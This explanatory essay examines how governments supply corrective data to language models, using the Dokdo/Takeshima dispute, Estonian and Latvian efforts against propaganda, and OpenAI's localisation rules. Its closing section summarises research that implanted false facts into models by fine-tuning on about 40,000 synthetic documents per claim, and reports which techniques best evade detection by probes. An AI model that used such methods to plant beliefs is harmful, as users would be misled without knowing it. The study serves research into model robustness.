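# Who settles contested facts when governments supply corrective fine-tuning data to language models

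## What corrective data is and how it enters a language model

Corrective data consists of examples or documents that someone supplies to change what a language model says about a particular subject. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers routinely use corrective data to fix mistakes in their own products. More recently, some governments have begun reporting answers they consider wrong about their country's history, territory or religions, scoring models on these subjects, or writing or paying for data that trains models to answer differently.

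Many of these corrections fix plain mistakes, but others take one side of an ongoing dispute. One example is the dispute over a group of islets between Korea and Japan, called Dokdo in Korean, Takeshima in Japanese, and the Liancourt Rocks in English. South Korea administers the islets, and Japan claims them. Both governments publish short statements of their position. When someone asks a chatbot whose territory the islets are, the reply depends on material that entered the model, or the system around it, at one or more of five points.

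### Where an answer comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Software takes a stretch of text from a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. The model picks up claims about the islets from this text, not from an entry that someone wrote. Pages that call them Korean and pages that call them Japanese all affect the parameters, and the language or wording of a question can affect which claim the model repeats.

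Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found this in a small test. They asked several models about the islets in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, with four questions in each language. Bllossom, a model built for Korean, took Korea's side in 12 of its 16 answers. Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, took Korea's side in all four answers when asked in Korean, but in only one of four when asked in Chinese. The models are small and now old, and each answered each question once, so the counts show that a lean exists but give little indication of its size. Kim and Kim also could not tell whether the lean came from openly partisan text or from a simple imbalance in the training data.

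A government can supply text for pretraining in bulk. Ohtake (2025) writes in *Research and development of large language models* that Japanese makes up only a small proportion of the data behind foreign models. In response, NICT, the state research institute where Ohtake works, will provide Japanese text it has collected over about 20 years for a model it is building with a Tokyo company, according to Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support*. The other way to influence pretraining is to change the web pages that developers collect. Seoul Shinmun's *만리장성이 한국까지?* (2026) reports that VANK, a Korean civic group, announced such an effort in August 2026. VANK had already listed eleven statements about Korean history that it considers distorted, taken from the websites of ten foreign organisations, including NASA and UNESCO.

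Pretraining is the hardest stage to undo. No single parameter holds the claim about the islets, so a developer cannot delete it directly. Training a new model without the pages that contain the claim would cost about as much as training the original. In practice, developers leave what the model learned in place and train it further on corrective data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its most common form, each example, or record, pairs a question with a target answer, which is the reply the model is trained to give. The procedure is much the same as in pretraining. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the target answer more probable after that question.

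A government can supply these records ready-made, or supply text from which others make them. Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) made records from government text in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, under a project of South Korea's science ministry to build national AI models. They extracted 357 learning outcomes from the state's 2022 social studies curriculum and kept the 158 with specifically Korean content. Language models turned each of these into questions in several phrasings, which one of the researchers checked and refined before translation. This gave 2,844 questions across four languages. Four other models then answered every question at three levels of difficulty, producing 34,128 records. One question was to explain briefly "why Dokdo belongs to South Korea", which presupposes that it does.

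A developer who has kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can remove the records and train that copy again. This takes far less computing than a new pretraining run, though any later training has to be repeated too. Any copies other people have already downloaded stay unchanged.

Developers also fine-tune on preferences. A preference record contains two answers to one question and marks which one a rater preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A ministry could supply these records or the raters. For the islets, a record might mark "Korean territory" as preferred over "disputed territory", which would train the model to avoid the second phrase as well as to use the first. Many developers also train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then use it to grade new answers to a wide range of questions. Removing a preference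 may therefore mean retraining the second model too.

The two remaining points of entry do not change the model's parameters. Many chatbots look up documents when a user asks a question and give the model the text they find along with the question. Anyone whose page ranks highly in that search supplies material to the model, and ministries publish many pages. In October 2025, a user searched for "Japanese territory" on Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, and the AI summary listed Dokdo as part of Japan's territory. The summary drew on material from Japan's Foreign Ministry. Naver said it acted as soon as it learned of the problem, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*.

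A company can block or replace a document in minutes, but it is harder to foresee how the replacement will change a model's answers. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) presents a case study of another dispute, among six countries over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Without any documents, OpenAI's model GPT-4o answered "PRC" to the question in Chinese and "Vietnam" to the question in English. When the search supplied English documents, the answers to the Chinese questions also changed to "Vietnam", although most of the documents took no side.

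Standing instructions, which developers call system messages, are text that a chatbot's operator places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. One line could tell the model to call the islets Dokdo. A government can ask a company to add such a line, or write it itself if it runs the service. Deleting the line removes the instruction from the next conversation onwards. A correction that a user types into the chat is weaker still, because it normally affects only that user's conversations and reaches the parameters only if the company later picks the conversation as training material. The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Inaccurate Historical Information in Generative AI* described a 2025 contest, run by South Korea's heritage agency, in which students "trained" chatbots by typing in corrections.

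### Four kinds of correction

Training software processes a correction about a king's name in the same way as a correction about a claim to an island, but the two differ in what could show them to be right.

Some corrections fix a plain error. When asked who created the Korean alphabet, a chatbot may name King Sejo. The creator was King Sejong, whose royal annals record that he made the script in 1443 and promulgated it in 1446, as The Asia Business Daily notes. This is a settled claim, meaning that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable dispute, even if someone denies it. It does no harm that a government agency supplied the correction, since anyone can check it against the annals.

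A second kind concerns interpretation, such as why a war began. Historians of the First World War agree on the dates of the ultimatums and mobilisations of 1914 but disagree about how much Germany was to blame. More documents may narrow the disagreement, but the answer isn't written in any document. An answer to such a question is a contested claim, meaning one on which informed people who apply accepted standards of evidence or judgement still disagree.

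The islets belong to a third kind, disputed legal status. The International Court of Justice could in principle decide the matter, but it can hear a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Japan has repeatedly proposed referring the matter to the court and that South Korea refuses. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Korean Government's Basic Position on Dokdo*, holds that there is no territorial dispute and therefore nothing for diplomats or judges to settle.

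Religious claims have no such common authority even in principle. Catholics and many Protestants read the words "this is my body" differently, and each church has its own way of deciding what scripture means. Anyone can check what a church teaches, but its members and outsiders use different standards to judge whether the teaching is the true meaning of the text.

A question that sounds factual, such as "Who invented it?", can have a disputed answer. *Same question, different history* (2026) lists 21 live disputes over historical credit, including the invention of printing with movable type, and tests them on 11 models in 12 languages. Korea's commemorations of movable type centre on a book, the *Jikji*, and hardly mention the man whom the test names as the Korean claimant, so a question that asks for a person may never bring out the Korean claim.

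One topic can also contain claims of different kinds. In May 2026 the British newspaper The Guardian changed a passage implying that Japan governs the islets to say that Korea does, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Dokdo Governed by Japan"?*. The original was plainly wrong, since who administers the islets is observable and both governments agree that Korea does, even though Japan calls this an illegal occupation. It is harder to say whether a name is wrong. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) lists the rendering of "Dokdo" as "Takeshima" among translation errors. "Takeshima" is the ordinary word in Japanese, but in an English text it sounds like taking Japan's side.

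### Three target answers

Suppose someone wants to teach a model how to answer "Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks?" Here are three records that would do it.

| Version | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks? | Dokdo belongs to South Korea by history, geography and international law. No dispute exists, and Korean sovereignty over Dokdo is irrefutable. |
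| Japanese | Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks? | Takeshima belongs to Japan by history and international law. South Korea is occupying the islets without any basis in international law. |
| Attributed | Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks? | South Korea administers the islets. It claims them as Dokdo, Japan claims them as Takeshima, and each cites history and law. |

The Korean version condenses the Foreign Ministry's statement. The Japanese version condenses the position that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives in *Japanese Territory*. Each is an official narrative, meaning an account that a government has adopted as its own. Both governments still hold these positions. In April 2026, Seoul summoned a Japanese diplomat the day after Tokyo's yearly foreign policy report repeated Japan's claim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Again Claims "Dokdo Is Japanese Territory"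 in Diplomatic Bluebook* (2026). The last version uses attribution, which means it says who holds each view and states as fact only what both sides accept.

Each answer is 21 words long. In a training file, each would follow a question, with markers separating the two, in the same format as a record that teaches the year a trial opened. The file would not include the "Version" column. A developer may keep notes on where a record came from, but in ordinary fine-tuning the software uses only the text. It cannot check an answer against a map or a treaty, and it would be equally effective at making any of the three more probable.

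Training data can also deliberately omit the source of an answer. Yoo and colleagues instructed the models that wrote the answers in their dataset to reflect the curriculum's objectives where relevant, but not to mention them. A user of a model trained on these records would get the Korean school curriculum's view without being told where it came from.

Their project used an automatic check that required any answer mentioning Takeshima to use the name Dokdo as well. The Japanese version in the table would fail that check and the other two would pass. The written criteria for quality control were stricter. They covered whether an answer keeps to the stance that South Korea's Foreign Ministry desires, and they named Dokdo as the term to use "instead of Takeshima". The attributed version would probably fail those criteria too.

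Many Koreans would object to the attributed version. When ChatGPT called the islets an internationally disputed territory in January 2024, Seo Kyung-duk, a professor in Seoul who campaigns on such matters, wrote to OpenAI that this was a major error, as The Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reported. The same year, South Korea's defence ministry revised a textbook for soldiers that had described the islets as under dispute. The new edition says there can be no territorial dispute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military Mental Education Textbook Marks Dokdo After 7 Months*. They have reason to object, because South Korea already holds the islets, and an answer that sets the two claims side by side gives Japan an equal standing that it lacks in practice. Attribution can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. The argument for attribution is that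 a reader who sees only the Korean version learns something false, since Japan does dispute the matter, and a reader who sees only the Japanese version may never learn that South Korea rests its claim on history and law.

Someone has to choose which answer to a contested question the model will learn. Yoo and colleagues declined to judge unresolved controversies, because their own judgement would add another source of bias, and had the answers follow the curriculum. That rule is defensible for a research team, but it leaves the decision to the ministry that publishes the curriculum. For a commercial chatbot, the developer chooses by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI promises never to use system messages, which are standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT itself. A version of ChatGPT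 for the United Arab Emirates would reportedly rely on further training instead of such instructions, and one person involved said that a key goal was a political line consistent with the monarchy's, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*.

A user who asks about the islets sees one answer and cannot tell that there were others. Who chooses among the three answers, by what standard, and who can challenge the choice?

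## How governments supply corrections today

A government that objects to a chatbot's answers usually can't change the model, because a foreign company owns it. The government can report errors, publish scores, release text or negotiate over a local version of the product, and the company then decides what to do. South Korea and Estonia rely mostly on this kind of persuasion, whereas China relies on approved datasets and the United States on its purchasing rules.

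### From schoolbooks to chatbots in South Korea

Koreans had been correcting foreign accounts of Korean history for more than twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. The South Korean government expects its embassies to report errors in foreign textbooks to local publishers and education authorities, supply the correct information and follow up until the book is changed. The results depend on how hard an embassy tries and whether the publishers and authorities respond. South China Morning Post's *Seoul rebukes embassies over foreign textbooks* reports that state auditors found errors in teaching materials from 81 countries and accused several embassies of ignoring repeated notices about them.

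Most of the errors were simple. Some Hungarian books said that Spain colonised the Korean peninsula from 1750 to 1850, and Laotian books said that 63 per cent of South Koreans worked in farming, when the true share is just over 5 per cent. A less simple error was in a textbook that placed Korea in the "Empire of Genghis Khan". Genghis Khan never ruled Korea, but it later became a vassal of the Mongol-led Yuan dynasty under his successors. An embassy that pointed out only that he never ruled Korea would leave pupils with a different wrong impression.

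VANK, the civic group that lists errors on the websites of NASA and UNESCO, began in 1999 and trains young people to correct foreign textbooks and web pages. In September 2025 it agreed to do the same for generative AI with the National Research Institute of Cultural Heritage, a state body, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Misinformation on Korean Cultural Heritage Provided by AI*. They now train teenagers and young adults as "AI cultural heritage ambassadors" to look for mistakes in AI output. When asked for the fountain at Deoksugung, a palace in Seoul, one system drew a pond like the one in another palace's garden. The second group of 76 ambassadors finished in July 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?*.

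The ambassadors respond to such mistakes by making digital content with the correct information. This is ordinary web material, which developers and search tools may or may not pick up. The institute singled out 19 of the 76 for proposing good ways to spread accurate information, which an ambassador could do without changing any chatbot's answers.

The heritage agency's contest, held from 28 July to 17 August 2025, required school and university students to submit screenshots of the information they had corrected and of the chatbot's new reply, The Asia Business Daily reported. But the screenshots show only that a chatbot changed its answer once for a student, and chatbots often do the same for users who are wrong.

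The science ministry set up a more formal procedure, which ran from 22 December 2025 to 21 January 2026. Any citizen who found a factual error by ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or another widely used model, including Korean ones, could post a screenshot on social media with a set hashtag and submit the link. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Report 'AI Lies' and Receive a Gift Certificate* (2025), reviewers would first check that the report was eligible and then try to reproduce the error. They needed to reproduce it because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and because a user can deliberately produce a strange answer with earlier instructions that the screenshot leaves out. The country's AI Safety Research Institute would then decide with relevant experts whether the answer was wrong. If it was, the company would receive a recommendation for improvement. Two hundred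 people with valid reports would win gift certificates worth 30,000 won, about 20 dollars.

The ministry hoped that talks with the companies would persuade them to adjust their algorithms or refine their data, but it did not offer them records to train on. Published results of the challenge are hard to find, so it is unclear how many errors the experts confirmed or whether any company acted on them.

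The experts who review a complaint decide what is true. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the science minister establishes, designates or operates the institute that makes the expert finding, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry that invites the complaints therefore also oversees the body that judges them. This hardly matters for a date or a king's name, but it would matter for a complaint that ChatGPT had called Dokdo disputed. The procedure led to a finding of error or no error, and The Asia Business Daily mentions no separate treatment for questions on which governments or historians disagree.

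### Korean services and Korean data

In October 2025, a Naver summary described Dokdo as Japanese territory. An internet user noticed it and told Seo Kyung-duk, the professor who had complained to OpenAI about the islets. Seo repeated the search and published the result on 30 October, The Asia Business Daily reported. No ministry in Seoul was involved. The summary also listed the Northern Territories, which Russia holds, and the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, as Japanese, so a Korean company's product had presented Japan's position in three territorial disputes as fact.

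There is no sign that Japan's Foreign Ministry sent Naver anything. It had published a page that suited the search, since someone who types "Japanese territory" may want to know what Japan claims. Naver's summary went wrong by not attributing the claim to Japan. Naver promised to base its summaries on search results "more appropriate to the query", which could mean keeping the Japanese page and attributing the claim, or dropping the page. Seo's remedy was to keep publishing accurate information about Dokdo in many languages, so that AI systems everywhere pick it up. Japan can do the same, and then their answers depend partly on which government publishes more or has pages that rank higher in search results.

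South Korea builds training data on a large scale for domestic use. Its science ministry spent more than 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024. In August 2026 the Board of Audit and Inspection reported serious gaps in how the state managed this programme. Agencies had duplicated one another's work. The privacy regulator, for example, had built a set of 1,000 oral images, all similar in subject to part of a set the ministry already had. Some public datasets had wrong labels or mismatched files, which would have made them difficult or impossible for developers to train on, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026).

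The audit covered training data in general, not corrections about history or territory, but it bears on how far a developer should trust a dataset because a government made it. An auditor can find a label attached to the wrong file, but recognizing that a label takes one side of a historical dispute requires a historian. A ministry that has trouble catching mismatched labels may not have arranged for a historian's review.

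The state also has influence over Korean developers that it lacks over OpenAI, because it chooses which of them to support in building national models. Edaily reported that in one evaluation for that programme, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) written by the National Information Society Agency counted for 15 points out of 100. The auditors had told the agency to look after its finished datasets better. Some mistakes in the competing models were embarrassing by any standard. A public test version of Motif, for example, put the meaningless word "hase" into the national anthem's line about preserving the nation forever. The clearest case of fine-tuning records that follow an official text also comes from this national effort. Yoo and colleagues derived 34,128 records from the school curriculum, meant for Korean models.

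### Four billion Estonian words

In early 2025 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced that Meta would get access to almost four billion words of Estonian collected by the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state research body. By that evening the ministry had changed the title of its press release to say that Meta was "interested in using" the collection, and it told a newspaper that it had made no separate deal, according to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*. The collection was already open data, which any developer could use.

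This is raw text for pretraining, with no questions or target answers. The minister, Lisa Pakosta, wanted it to make models write better Estonian and understand Estonian culture. But raw text carries opinions, so a model that learns from Estonian newspapers will pick up how they describe the Soviet period, even though nobody chose the articles for that purpose. When asked whether she would also meet China's DeepSeek, Pakosta said she would, but that Estonia viewed countries with other values and legal systems differently.

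The announcement started a dispute within the government, mainly about Pakosta's further idea of giving AI companies free access to media content, including the archive of the public broadcaster, ERR. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia should not hand over such material to the first company that asked. Culture Minister Heidy Purga called the country's databases worth their weight in gold and pointed out that Meta did business in Estonia without paying taxes there. An adviser in her ministry distinguished a collection of words, which the state might share, from the articles, books and films that authors had made with those words. Education Minister Kristina Kallas supported Pakosta, provided that the state first settled copyright and personal data issues. She argued that without more text, Estonian would grow weaker as technology developed. ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving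 Estonian content to AI companies for free* describes ministers arguing about price and ownership, but not about whose version of events models would learn from the archive.

### Estonia's propaganda score

The Institute of the Estonian Language now also publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models on six benchmarks. Its *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* describes the leaderboard as independent. Most of the benchmarks test language or knowledge, but one, "Propaganda Resistance", tests how models handle claims that Russia spreads about Estonia and its neighbourhood. According to the institute, a model's overall score is the simple average of its scores on the benchmarks it was tested on, so for a model tested on all six, the propaganda benchmark counts as much as the one on idioms.

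For the 2026 results, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in Estonian, English and Russian. The questions covered 14 narratives that recur in Russian influence campaigns. Some questions were neutral, some biased and some manipulative. In an invented example, a neutral question would ask what happened in Tallinn in September 1944, a biased one would ask how the Red Army liberated the city, and a manipulative one would ask for a speech thanking the liberators. The models had no web search or other tools, so the test measured what they had learned in training.

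Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for answers that repeated Russian talking points. The researchers had calibrated this judge, and experts from Propastop, an Estonian blog that exposes Russian propaganda, had validated it, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, evidently out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second. Models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba came next. All of the models from Mistral, the leading French developer, finished in the bottom third.

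The scoring rewards a model for avoiding a particular list of claims. A score of 95.2 means that the judge seldom found those claims in the answers, not that 95 per cent of the answers were true. A model that recited the Estonian government's position on every question could probably score very well. The list didn't include the Chinese government's claims, so the high rank of Alibaba's model doesn't show how it handles them.

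The grading may also have been biased, because a Claude model judged other Claude models, and a model acting as judge can favour text that resembles its own. The check by human experts makes this less of a concern, as does a separate finding about Mistral, at the other end of the table. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims in 36.67 per cent of its tests. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, Mistral responded to the Estonian result by saying that the institute had tested models without their usual optimisation, and it stressed its own filtering. The objection is partly valid, because a finished chatbot has instructions, filters and search that a bare model lacks, but it applies less to a school or public agency that downloads an open model and runs it unmodified.

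The differences between languages are probably the most useful result. The best models answered much the same in all three languages, while weaker models' scores varied by up to 15 per cent, and cheap and open models did markedly worse in Russian. *Pētījums* (2026), by the Latvian news site BNN, reports that loaded questions nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer in some cases. A developer could use these findings to repair a model without adopting anyone's view of history.

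The institute chose the narratives with the help of Propastop's specialists. Volunteers write the blog anonymously, according to Klaassen, who is one of them, in *Tracking Propaganda Narratives in Media* (2022). They have good reasons for anonymity in a country next to Russia, but outsiders can't look up who put a given claim on the list or what training in history that person had. Their judgement also has critics in Estonia. When the blog publicised some online posts about a "Narva People's Republic", named after a largely Russian-speaking border city, it admitted that it couldn't tell who was behind them. Kiisler argued in *Propastop and the 'Narva republic'* that hardly anyone would have noticed the posts if Propastop had not publicised them.

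A post on the blog shows how a list of this kind can mix disputes over facts with disputes over wording. In September 2026 the Russian embassy in Tallinn wrote that the Red Army had "liberated" the city on 22 September 1944. Propastop's *In September 1944, Tallinn Was Conquered, not Liberated* (2026) calls the claim false. Nobody disputes that Soviet troops entered Tallinn that day, or that Estonia did not regain its independence until 1991. "Liberated" is misleading because it obscures the second fact. "Conquered" is closer to what followed but leaves out that the city had been under German occupation. The post is not part of the benchmark, but if the benchmark contained a question on this, a model could report both facts and who uses which word. Its score would then depend on whether the judge treated merely mentioning "liberation" as repeating a talking point.

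The institute's scale is still easier to defend than some others. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports a test that counted the share of "pro-Ukrainian" answers, which ranged from 7 to 40 per cent. A model can score higher on that measure by taking a side, even where the accurate answer favours neither. The Estonian test only penalises a model for repeating one side's claims, so a careful, neutral answer can, at least in principle, get full marks.

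A benchmark supplies no training data, but it influences developers through reputation and sales. A developer that wants Estonian customers has a reason to improve its rank, and may write its own fine-tuning data to do so. The institute would then have shaped the model's answers indirectly, and the developer would have decided what a good answer looks like by guessing what the judge prefers.

### Latvia's filter

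A developer can also change what a model learns by removing text from its training data. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this when it built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, with European Union funding. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters against Russian propaganda, and a different party decided what each one removed.

The first removed whole websites that were on EU sanctions lists or on a list of restricted sites kept by Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council. Bergmanis and colleagues say this was compliance with the law and involved no editorial choice. The EU sanctions they cite forbid broadcasting and distributing the content, and it isn't obvious that training a model on a page amounts to either. Still, the list had a public author and a legal basis, and a media company has already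 challenged the EU ban in court, though it lost.

Tilde designed the second filter itself after its researchers found that the first had left a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in Russian. They sorted the Russian texts into 200 topics, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. They did not apply this filter to the other languages.

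Bergmanis and colleagues argue in their defence that Russian law makes the Russian web one-sided. Since March 2022, people in Russia can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and a law on "LGBT propaganda" restricts what they may publish on that subject. The remaining texts therefore don't show what Russians would write if they were free to. They also point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to find readers.

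This is a strong argument for distrusting Russian text on the war, but a weaker one for deleting text by topic. A keyword such as "war" identifies a text's subject but not the writer's view, so the filter would also remove work by exiled journalists who oppose the invasion, or a Russian-speaking Latvian's memoir of the 1940s. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from places such as forums. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter for comparison, and they ran no formal test of political bias, so it is unknown whether the deletion changed the model's answers. They warn that the model may still sometimes produce Russian propaganda.

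### OpenAI's terms for local versions

Some governments negotiate directly with a company. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would bring ChatGPT Edu to Estonia's secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. An education ministry official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that Estonia had wanted a European product and talked to Mistral first, but found that the company could not yet offer what it needed. OpenAI (2026) reports that the service had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026, and that the education ministry was leading the project through a foundation called AI Leap.

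OpenAI is also piloting a localised ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the terms for such versions. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit information, each affected response must tell the user what type is missing and why, but not the information itself. The response must also identify anything OpenAI has added.

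These rules work well for a correction that removes or inserts a fact, but they are harder to apply to a school curriculum, which mostly selects which facts to teach. If Estonian pupils learn more about the deportations of 1949 than about the battles of 1944, and the localised ChatGPT adopts the same emphasis, OpenAI has to judge whether its own product has changed the balance of facts or merely become relevant to its users. The duty to identify additions would at least rule out what Yoo and colleagues did in South Korea, where they told models to follow the curriculum without mentioning it.

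OpenAI makes these promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The programme that includes Estonia also covers Jordan, where over a million students have used a national assistant called Siraj. It is unclear whether the promises extend to an assistant like Siraj. The United Arab Emirates is also in the programme. If the report is right that a version of ChatGPT for that country would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's, that version would be hard to reconcile with the rule on balance.

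OpenAI's publications about Estonia don't mention fine-tuning data from the government. The Korean reports, the Estonian word collection and the Latvian site list also don't confirm that a government has delivered such data to a foreign developer. A delivery may still have happened, since companies rarely list what they train on and a ministry could send a file without announcing it.

### Whether governments should do this

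The best argument for state supply is that small languages have too little text. TildeOpen's builders tried to treat languages equally, but they had 397 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, 15 billion of Estonian and 10 billion of Latvian. A company has little commercial reason to close such a gap, and Krister Kruusma, a researcher at the Estonian institute, told journalists that Estonia itself had still not released enough text. Public archives are the obvious source. A government can supply them without deciding what is true, and the main questions are who owns the text and what it should cost, which the Estonian ministers argued about.

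Real errors are another good reason for governments to supply corrections. For a study that NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published in November 2026, researchers put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election to four AI services over ten weeks and collected 18,263 answers. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 per cent cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, against 9.8 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Latvian, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). The share in Russian was still 17.8 per cent when only sources owned outright by such a state were counted. An answer can cite a Russian outlet to report what Russia claims, so the figures measure exposure, not false statements. They also cover only what the services found and cited, which a cleaner training set or more Latvian text would not necessarily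 change. But they suggest that Latvia's Russian speakers get worse information about their own election than their neighbours do, which gives a government reason to complain.

Supporters also appeal to democracy. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak of the AI Leap programme says that if the state doesn't steer AI in schools, "it's the market and the private companies that does it". Voters can remove a minister of education, but they have no such power over OpenAI. This is a fair argument about Estonian classrooms, where the state already decides what pupils study, but it is weaker when a correction goes into a model that people use everywhere. If OpenAI accepted South Korea's answer about Dokdo, Japanese users, who can't vote in Korean elections, would receive it too. Even within one country, a majority's mandate to run the schools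 doesn't make its account of the past correct, and in Estonia and Latvia the Russian-speaking minority often remembers that past differently.

A company that accepts corrections because a government sent them would have trouble refusing corrections from another government. Russia's embassy in Tallinn could report the word "conquered" as an error, with a screenshot and a reference to a state archive. OpenAI could reject that report on the evidence, but it would then have to judge South Korea's reports on the evidence too.

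## What corrective training does to a model's answers

After a developer trains a model on a correction it has accepted, the model may still give the old answer in some languages or settings. The training may also change answers to questions that nobody meant to correct.

### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

The software splits the target answer in each fine-tuning record into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a number called the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make that number smaller. The usual formula is:

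L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the n tokens of the target answer, and θ (theta) is the full set of the model's parameters. The term p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) is the probability that a model with those parameters gives to the second token, given the question and the first token. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls further below 0 as the probability shrinks. The minus sign turns the sum into a positive number, which is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability.

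If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three probabilities, 0.36. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the answer.

A toy model can answer "Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks?" with only one of two tokens, "Korea" or "Japan". It initially gives "Korea" a probability of 0.20, and a developer trains it repeatedly on a record with "Korea" as the target. The model has a score for each token, and in this example each round of training raises the score for "Korea" relative to the score for "Japan" by one minus the current probability of "Korea".

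| Times trained on the record | Probability of "Korea" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

If the model had started at 0.20 for "Japan" and the record had "Japan" as its target, the numbers would be the same. The formula contains the question, the answer and the parameters, but no term for whether the answer is true.

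If a file contains three records that answer "Korea" to a question for every one that answers "Japan", the average loss on those records is lowest when the model gives "Korea" a probability of 0.75. Adding copies of the "Japan" record would lower that figure, though the copies contain no new evidence. Real models follow this pattern less exactly because they use the same parameters to answer many questions, so training on one record also affects answers to other questions.

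### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far this effect reaches by training models on 24 false claims. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others misstated real events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, then about 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. They compared this method with stating the fact in the model's standing instructions and with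 editing particular parameters directly.

The researchers said that a model "believed" a fact if it behaved as though the fact were true, and they tested this in three ways. First, they set tasks where the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the model by telling it that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Third, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

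Training on documents did well on the first two tests for most of the facts. The warning about false training reduced agreement with the facts only slightly, and the trained models often produced counterarguments that cited details from the invented documents. Letting a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. The results were less robust for facts that contradicted basic science. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

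The strictest version of the third test used 20 false and 20 true facts, all implanted in one small model. The probes picked out most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods in the test.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the training documents and found that consistency and repetition mattered far more than whether the documents seemed to come from a credible source. For the more plausible facts, a smaller set of documents shown many times worked about as well as the full 40,000. Variety helped with the harder facts. For one of these, agreement fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they cut the number of different documents to 2,000 but kept the total amount of training the same.

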